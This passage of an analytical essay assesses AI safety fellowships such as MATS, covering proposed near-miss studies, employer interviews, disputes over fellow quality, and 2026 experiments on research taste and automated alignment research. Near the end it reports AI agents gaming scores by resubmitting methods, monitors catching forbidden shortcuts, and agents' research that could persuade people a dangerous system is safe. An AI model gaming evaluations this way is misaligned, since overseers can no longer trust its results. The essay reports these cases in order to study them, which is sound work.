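4. Look up what both groups did, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so that nobody has to answer a survey. Ideally, the person recording the outcomes doesn't know who attended.
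5. Test whether outcomes jump at the threshold. If there are too few people for this, compare the accepted applicants with the near misses directly.

Thomas-Walters argues that applicants near the threshold are about equally promising, citing ratings of 60 junior researchers that Lawrence Chan collected from a senior researcher. The average rating hardly changed over time, but individual ratings typically moved by 1.4 points out of ten. One of the two strongest performers had seemed below average at first. This suggests that small differences in score mean little.

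MATS would have to adapt the design, because mentors rank the applicants to their own streams and there is no single threshold. It could compare the last people each stream accepted with the first people on its waiting list. Anyone on the list who later got a place would have to be handled separately.

Small samples are still a serious problem. If 70% of fellows and 50% of near misses were working in the field after eighteen months, a simple comparison would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figure for near misses were 60%, it would need about 360 in each group. A full regression discontinuity analysis would need even more. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to combine their data, which would give a more reliable average but less information about any one programme. A study that is too small could also do harm if funders read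 "no detectable effect" as "no effect".

Many near misses will join another fellowship or reapply the next year, so the study, like the NIH grant studies, would measure only the value of one programme over the next best option. The researchers could reduce this problem by recording which other programmes each person attended.

### Exceptional fellows and Kidd's objections

Someone who had worked on admissions at ML4Good objected that the study would compare the wrong people. A bootcamp might accept fifteen people mainly for the best three, who could have more impact than the other twelve combined. Comparing the applicants ranked fifteenth and sixteenth would not show how the bootcamp affected those three.

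Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the threshold. That argument is reasonable for getting a job but less so for research quality. The NIH programme for young doctors seemed to increase highly cited papers about as much as ordinary ones, so good training may well help strong people too. A near-miss study can't settle this, but it can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

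Kidd objected mostly to a bolder suggestion, that MATS should choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round. He said that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors want only the best people. He thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so wasting their time on a worse match could be a serious loss. He also expects very capable AI within a few years, and MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, usually take six to eighteen months to appear.

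These are good reasons to hesitate over a lottery, but they hardly apply to a study of old applications. Such a study wouldn't affect whom mentors choose, and the eighteen months have already passed for people who applied in 2023 or 2024. Thomas-Walters also pointed out that researchers can test Kidd's claim about speed by comparing how long fellows and near misses took to get their first safety job. If MATS brings people into the field a year early and only five years remain, that year is worth a lot, even if all of them would have entered eventually.

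Kidd accepted that independent analysis by a capable team would be better than internal analysis. He would fund an independent evaluator himself if MATS were not among the organisations being assessed, but he doubted that enough people had the necessary knowledge of AI safety. Evaluators need little of that knowledge to look up jobs and papers, but they do need it to judge the research. Neither of the proposed outcomes measures quality, so a programme that turned near misses into mediocre full-time researchers would do well on both. Experts could rate a sample of papers from each group without knowing who had been a fellow. This would take up senior researchers' time, which is scarce in the field, but only once and for perhaps a few dozen papers.

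## What hiring managers, mentors and critics report

Employers see how former fellows do at work, funders see many programmes side by side, and fellows see what the rest of their cohort understands. They notice problems that don't show up in lists of jobs and papers, though most of them have a stake in what they report and few have counted anything.

### Employers

MATS has twice interviewed people in the field about hiring. In early 2024 it spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

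After the 2024 interviews, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Connectors create new agendas, usually by linking theory to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. The types are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one.

In 2024 the safety teams at AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had more ideas for experiments than people to run them. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, and began to need Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Few organisations wanted Connectors, since most small ones exist to pursue their founding Connector's ideas. One reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The number of vacancies for Connectors is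 therefore a poor guide to how many new research agendas the field could use.

By late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. MATS had not checked how accurate the 2024 forecasts were, so it is hard to know how much to trust this one.

Because senior supervisors are scarce, employers can't risk hiring someone who turns out to need a lot of help. They rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, ahead of interviews, credentials and even publications. This is sensible for each employer, but it favours applicants who already know the right people. If the number of trainees doubles and the number of well-known referees doesn't, more good applicants will lack a reference from someone employers trust.

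Employers also complained that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS's extension of six to twelve months should help. Yet some employers wanted a shorter, four-week trial that would let them assess four or five times as many people, even if less research got done. Both requests make sense, because a month may be enough to see whether someone suits a team but not whether they choose good problems.

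Some large organisations had people free to manage newcomers but couldn't get permission to create the posts. AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety measures into their products, because they already know the company's systems, so more fellows would do little to fill those jobs.

Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself and mostly reported general impressions, so readers can't tell whether three people or twenty made a particular complaint. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are an important route to jobs. The central finding is more believable because it is less convenient for MATS, which trains mostly junior people and would benefit if employers had room for them.

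Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* also gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to replace senior people. It covers 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and has supplied much of the alignment field's money and staff. On average, they would have wanted about $455,000 in compensation for hiring their second choice instead of their first for a senior post, but only $89,000 for a junior one. Some found such questions too difficult, and many of the posts had nothing to do with AI.

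### The shortage of managers and organisers

Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared research centre in Berkeley, argue in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026) that the field is shorter of generalists than of researchers. By generalists they mean people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organisations. In their experience, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy gets hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the main requirements. They based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, whose organisations they did not name.

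They also compared the number of people in training, expecting around 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and seven other programmes to train about 300. Żurek gave the larger figure without a method. It comes from a separate projection, which used public and private information and extrapolated from data up to late 2024. The list of programmes includes policy fellowships and part-time schemes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, so the number of people doing full-time alignment research under a mentor will be far below 2,000.

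The comparison is weak evidence of a shortage, because people can learn to manage staff or run events in almost any industry. It matters only if outsiders can't do these jobs in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation think that outsiders can handle finance, law and human resources, but that programme managers need to know the field well.

Employers disagree about whether to hire experienced professionals from outside the field. In a separate set of interviews in 2026, mostly with governance and field-building organisations, one employer described hiring an experienced professional who knew nothing about AI safety and learned enough within weeks. But a hiring manager in another discussion preferred a researcher to a business graduate for a senior management job, because teaching a researcher to manage people adequately is much easier than teaching a manager to judge technical priorities. Both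 could be right about different jobs, since someone from outside can probably run a conference, but a research manager has to notice when a project is unlikely to succeed. The shortage of research managers, who come from the same small group of experienced researchers as mentors, may therefore matter most for research quality.

Whether the field needs generalists more than researchers also depends on how one counts. In 2024 many interviewees told MATS that for every one or two Connectors they wanted about ten Amplifiers, who would manage some 50 Iterators. An employer hiring in those proportions has five times as many openings for Iterators as for Amplifiers, but can't fill most of the Iterator openings until it finds Amplifiers to manage them.

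Clay has also argued, partly on the basis of the Rethink Priorities survey, that the field neglects everyone except researchers. Respondents rated the value of leadership and strategy at 6.8 out of 7 and generally rated technical skills lower. But the survey is very weak evidence of what alignment needs, because the question covered the whole of effective altruism, including global health and animal welfare, and the organisers had chosen guests with a particular focus on branding and funding.

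Kairos and Constellation also had a programme to promote. Their article announced the Generator Residency, a three-month course for generalists, and Topaz, who co-wrote it, co-founded Kairos. According to *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer*, the first residents' projects included a workshop for experienced professionals who might move into AI safety and a candidate directory for several organisations to share. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one within a year of finishing, so the result should be known in summer 2027.

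### Funders

Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argued in March 2026 that more people should recruit and train others. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally able friend to enter the field adds a whole career's work to it. She thinks many of the people now joining organisations such as Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, about as much as Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety.

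Bergal's main evidence is the 2023 survey of 329 people, in which 60% said that their four main influences included a programme or organisation her team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the figure as "over 60%" and describes the respondents as people in AI safety, but the survey covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks in general or seemed likely to. 80,000 Hours is not a neutral source here, because it receives money from Coefficient Giving and a fifth of the respondents named it as an influence.

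The survey is better evidence for university groups and careers advice than for fellowships. Only six people named MATS, which was still new. The survey also can't show whether the programmes brought in good researchers, because the funder chose whom to ask. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, described the method of a similar survey in 2020. Its staff and advisers picked 242 people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and some of the advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about. Although 217 of the 242 replied, a high response rate can't correct for this selection.

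Respondents in 2020 had typically first heard of effective altruism two to four years before an adviser would have recommended them. With a similar delay, a funder relying on such a survey would learn little about people entering the field in 2026 until 2028 to 2030, and would discover a fall in quality several cohorts too late.

80,000 Hours also estimates the effect of BlueDot, a team of seven that has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. The estimate assumes the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to almost 100 extra careers. The 1,000 figure is puzzling because the same article puts the entire field at just over 1,000 people in 2025. Either BlueDot defines AI safety jobs much more broadly, or most of the field has taken its courses.

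The articles by Bergal, 80,000 Hours, and Kairos and Constellation agree that field-building is short of people, but they are not independent. 80,000 Hours thanks Bergal and Topaz for comments on drafts and repeats the estimates from Kairos and Constellation, who refer readers to Bergal and 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving funds both 80,000 Hours and Constellation.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is better placed to compare field-building with research because Redwood does alignment research and has hosted MATS fellows. He told Bergal that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed. He found it very unclear whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more to increase the amount of safety research.

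Bergal's argument assumes that the friend goes on to do useful work. A person who helped recruit at safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 remembered one participant as the clearest success in changing someone's plans. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, MATS replied that it had eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The 2024 alumni survey implied a ratio of about 35 to one, even without counting independent researchers, though the two figures may use different definitions. The same reply suggested that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, while Kidd had earlier said five to ten. On either estimate, the programme's benefit to safety far outweighs the harm from its alumni who work on capabilities. But nobody has measured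 how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets, and MATS has an obvious incentive to give a high number.

### The dispute over newer fellows

In November 2025 Kidd and Oliver Habryka argued about dilution in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and has long experience choosing whom to fund. Kidd wrote that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka replied that the median fellow had very obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He accepted that they might be better machine-learning researchers, but thought they contributed less to the field.

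Habryka also rejected Kidd's view that the field can grow quickly and rely on filters to maintain quality. He expects some rejected applicants to learn to fool the filters or to press for lower standards, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd replied that he had not felt much pressure of this kind from them, though it might come later.

Kidd defended the fellows by citing admission figures. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished the application). Its acceptance rate for mentors had also fallen, from 100% to 27%. Habryka answered that he would expect acceptance rates to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

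Kidd added that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently increased. The claim about ratings is doubtful, because *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows no steady rise in them over the last three cohorts before the exchange, although he may also have had earlier cohorts in mind. Coding scores did little to predict which fellows their mentors rated highly, so an increase in those scores would be weak evidence that fellows had improved.

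Kidd and Habryka disagreed less than they seemed to on one point. Kidd thought the share of strong Connectors had fallen, but that their number had generally risen because the programme was bigger. With invented percentages, 20% of the 31 fellows in 2022 would be six people, and 10% of the 120 in 2026 would be twelve. Habryka would then be less likely to meet a Connector in a typical conversation, even though MATS was training more of them.

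Kidd denied that half of the fellows couldn't explain the risk. He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, and he approved of fellows spending more time on experiments than on reading about strategy. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took much interest.

Simon Lermen, who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts, thought quality had probably declined slightly. A few people in the fourth cohort impressed him a great deal, and fewer did in the eighth, but the fourth also had more people he considered very incompetent. This suggests that MATS had become better at rejecting weak candidates and perhaps worse at finding exceptional ones. If a few people do most of the important work, this could harm the field even if average quality improved.

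Lermen partly agreed with Habryka about fellows' understanding. Some fellows in the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but he believed most were very concerned. The fourth cohort had to take an online course on the basics before starting, but the eighth did not. His evidence is his own memory of the two cohorts, and he had two more years of experience when he judged the eighth.

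Jeremy Gillen, another former fellow, argued that it is very difficult to get other people to work on the right problem, because they switch to an easier one that turns out to be useless. He accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. Gillen later called his comment a "very low effort criticism without argument" and praised MATS as the best-run organisation he had encountered. He still thought that it, like most of the field, had the wrong priorities.

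The mentors do seem to have changed. Another commenter looked at those listed under "agency", the study of what makes something pursue goals. A recent round had five, only two of whom worked on the basic principles. An early cohort had six people working on roughly that subject, despite having fewer mentors overall. This fits both Kidd's explanation and Gillen's complaint, since they disagree about whether the newer work is useful, not about what has changed.

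Early fellows could also leave with serious misunderstandings. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalled that after finishing the second cohort, he thought language models only simulate text and so were unlikely to become dangerous agents, and that a little extra training would probably leave them safe. He presented this view to people who were learning about alignment, and now regrets it. He could explain a view of the risk fluently, an ability Habryka finds missing in newer fellows, but he later judged that view wrong.

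### Technical skill and understanding

Kidd and Habryka are partly measuring different things. Coding scores and job placements mostly reflect whether a fellow can carry out research, while Habryka cares more about whether the fellow knows which research is worth doing. Mentors' ratings could reflect either ability. Habryka suspects the ratings have stayed high because more mentors now want machine-learning skill and little else, so he asked for ratings broken down by mentor.

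Some people in these discussions doubt that every fellow needs to understand the larger problem. They point out that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that a programmer can build an excellent research tool without worrying about human extinction. This argument is good while a mentor chooses the fellow's work, but weaker for people who will later choose their own projects, supervise others or decide between a safety job and a capabilities job. Mentors mainly need someone who can finish the current project, and they have less reason to care what that person does in five years. One commenter who had wanted to leave selection entirely to mentors came to accept this.

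The employers' forecast also supports Habryka's view. Kidd said MATS trains and places people "predominantly as 'Iterators'", and employers expect AI to take over much of what Iterators do. If the employers are right, fellows who can only carry out other people's ideas will become less useful, perhaps within a few years of finishing.

MATS could easily check Habryka's estimate that half of its fellows can't explain the risk. Lermen suggested questions to answer without the internet or an AI model, such as why training a system with rewards might lead it to seek power. Using these questions for admission would soon reward memorised answers, but MATS could instead ask them of 40 randomly chosen fellows at the end of a programme. If half of them failed, the true share would probably be between about 35% and 65%, which is precise enough to distinguish Habryka's estimate from one of 10%.

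It is harder to find out whether understanding has declined, because nobody can go back and interview the early cohorts. But MATS has research plans from 2023 onwards in which fellows explained what danger their project addressed. People from both sides of the argument could grade these without seeing names or dates, though AI help with writing may make the recent ones look better. Comparing plans written under the same mentors in different years would also test Kidd's explanation. If the later fellows understand as much as the earlier ones, the change comes from the mix of mentors. If they understand less, MATS is admitting different people or teaching them less.

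None of this would show that better understanding leads to better research. To test that, MATS would have to follow the fellows it interviewed and, perhaps two years later, ask experts to rate the first projects those fellows chose for themselves. Gillen and Kidd would rate many of the projects very differently, so it would be best to report each camp's ratings separately. If even MATS's critics thought that fellows who did badly in the interview had chosen projects as good as the others did, Habryka's complaint would be much weaker.

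## Experiments on research taste and automated research

Expert ratings can only show whether fellows choose good projects if experts largely agree on what a good project is. In 2026 researchers tested whether they do, mainly to find out whether AI models could make the same judgements. If models can do much of what junior or senior researchers do now, the field may need fewer new people or need to train them differently.

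### How far experts agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions, most of which came from projects pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Each researcher scored three proposals for the same question at a time, from 1 to 5, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Two pairs judged the proposals for each question. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

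| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Suppose one proposal in each comparison is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 53% of the time, each picks the better proposal only about 62% of the time.

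Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement among confident researchers rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure comes from about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. Selecting clearer cases raised agreement more. For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, which implies, by the same formula, that each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time.

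Experts seem to share a standard for clear cases, but only about one in twenty comparisons on the same question met both conditions for a clear case. Agreement might be higher for ordinary proposals. The proposals tested here all came from one model and had passed several quality filters, so they probably differed less than the ideas a mentor hears in a year. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

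Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. Misreadings, confusing text and ambiguity about the question accounted for 28%, and ignorance of earlier work for another 9%. More careful reading and better knowledge of the literature could reduce these disagreements. But 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter. Kidd and Gillen disagree in much the same way about which research is useful. A programme that wants to rate fellows' project choices therefore needs several raters for each project, and should report how much they disagree.

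### A taste test for applicants

MATS tried to measure research taste directly in its summer 2026 admissions. Some streams used an exercise called the "nanobot scenario", which asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. About 394 people took it, roughly half of those who reached the third stage of the empirical track.

MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* uses AUC to measure how well scores predict which applicants mentors ranked. AUC is how often an applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than one they didn't, and guessing would give 0.5. Among the people who took the research taste test, the central application score alone had an AUC of 0.625. Adding the first part of the test raised it to 0.676, so the combined score would put about 68 of 100 such pairs in the right order instead of 63.

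The gain of 0.051 has a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.104, so the test may have added nothing. It was also the largest gain among the eight additions MATS tried, and the largest of several uncertain results tends to be an overestimate. But MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found almost no correlation (0.03) between the taste score and the central score, so if the taste test measures something real, it is something the application form does not measure.

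Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. This comparison is partly circular because the streams apparently saw the results before they chose. MATS will have to compare the scores with fellows' later performance to find out whether the test identifies good researchers. Range restriction will again make a useful test look weak.

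MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools. These people averaged 64 points, the same as the group that exceeded expectations. Anyone who cheated without being caught would probably have seemed to have excellent taste, so a future version of the test may have to take place in an interview.

### What models can judge

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 comparisons to 19 AI models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because if 19 unrelated models all guessed, the luckiest would typically score almost 60%. But Fable 5 scored 48% at the lowest reasoning effort and improved when it reasoned for longer. It also scored 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals on different questions, which is harder to explain by luck.

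These figures imply that Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 comparisons right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Accuracy on these comparisons rose by 17 percentage points when the models couldn't see the question.

Doing well on general tests of AI agents doesn't seem to be enough for a model to compare safety proposals well. Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on those tests, both scored near chance on the proposals. With only 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

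In the comments under *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. A team member accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Before these discussions, individual researchers barely agreed with one another, so the benchmark doesn't show that a typical researcher working alone would beat Fable 5.

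Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they design experiments and learn from the results. Each model proposed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent, which was the same for every model, ran them. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much.

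Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this method penalises good approaches that nobody published, and a model can match the broad directions by following research trends. The evidence that AI can design experiments for a given problem is stronger than the evidence that it can choose problems.

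### Agents on measurable alignment problems

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that alignment researchers expect to face with very capable systems. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance that a model loses when it learns from a weaker model instead of from correct answers. This took 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000.

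*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to two days.

1. An agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a new training method.
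2. A monitoring model checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and rejected it if its general abilities had got significantly worse.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a safety test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

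For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The 20% seems to be an average over all human ideas, while the 85% is for the agents' best methods.

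Even comparing the agents' best methods with the researchers' best ideas would be unfair, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, while the researchers could submit an idea only once and never saw how it did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The researchers might have fixed some of these ideas after a single test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

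Their other experiment, which is more relevant to mentoring, compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion had no detectable benefit on these problems. But the agents had read the human literature and followed it closely, and 98% of their methods for the sycophancy problem were versions of one published approach.

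People also decided what the agents should optimise. This mattered a great deal because when agents optimised a single safety test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper, notes that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. The revised title replaces "Reliably" with the narrower "Well-characterized".

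### Agents on open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that had no score to improve. The problems were the main questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning, and further money for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

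They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

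An AI reviewer also regularly criticized the agents' work and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unused. Their weakness was research taste, since they gave up good ideas too early and kept weak ones too long.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed much the same problems, but newer models may do better. The experiment also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and a first-time fellow given six days might also have produced work they would reject.

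The team's own forecasts suggest that it is hard to predict which jobs AI will take over. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to hit engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame all but one of the obstacles they met.

### Fewer juniors, or faster ones

Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those prices, an organisation with a well-specified problem has little reason to hire a junior person to try variations on a known method. This supports the employers who expect AI to take over routine experiments. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people will still have to decide which measures are worth improving, work out what could go wrong and interpret surprising results. If so, programmes should select more carefully for judgement and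 train fewer people to run experiments.

But the same tools could let newcomers contribute sooner. A biologist or economist with a good question no longer needs a year of programming practice to test it. Chen and Baig were both in Anthropic's fellowship when they led their studies, so recent trainees are already directing this kind of work. However, they had experienced co-authors and a lot of computing power, which most newcomers lack.

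Which effect is larger depends partly on how much checking the agents' work needs. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 1,601 short papers in Chen's study would take one person about 13 weeks. Monitors in that study caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who read the agents' records often form mistaken impressions.

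Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest where mistakes are hard for people to spot. A newcomer who can't yet tell a sound result from a misleading one could therefore take up more of a mentor's time with twenty agents than when working alone.

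### Learning judgement when agents do the experiments

People may acquire that ability by doing the tasks that agents are taking over. Phyllis Margaretten had struggled to grow a difficult virus herself, which led her to notice in 1945 that the standard ones might be unusually easy to study. She might have missed this if a machine had grown the viruses and reported only the successes. An organisation that stops giving such work to juniors saves money now, but could have nobody to replace its senior researchers in ten years.

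Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in research. The opposite could happen, since fixing a broken software installation teaches little about which questions matter. With an agent, a fellow might take ten ideas instead of one from hypothesis to result in three months, and get far more practice at deciding what to do next. That would help only if the fellow makes the decisions, because a fellow who approves whatever the agent suggests could finish ten projects and learn very little.

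Explicit methods of teaching taste are also rare. The closest is the exercise in *TASTE*, in which researchers commit to a score and a confidence level, explain their reasons to someone who disagrees, and then revise. The exercise requires few resources and reveals misreadings and gaps in knowledge. But agreement didn't rise overall, and Baig and colleagues didn't set out to test whether the participants became better judges of later proposals.

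A programme could also adapt the method of Kirgis and colleagues to train fellows. A fellow would get the question behind an unpublished paper, spend two days planning how to answer it, and go through the plan with the authors, who know which approaches failed. The fellow would get feedback on their choice of approach without spending months on experiments. The exercise would also provide the human comparison the original study lacked.

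MATS is large enough to test whether hands-on work affects how well fellows plan research. It could randomly assign half of a cohort of 120 to run their own experiments for the first month, while the other half directed AI agents. At the end, every fellow would plan a new project without AI, and several experts would rate the plans without knowing which group each fellow had been in. With 60 people in each group, the study would probably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but could easily miss a smaller one.
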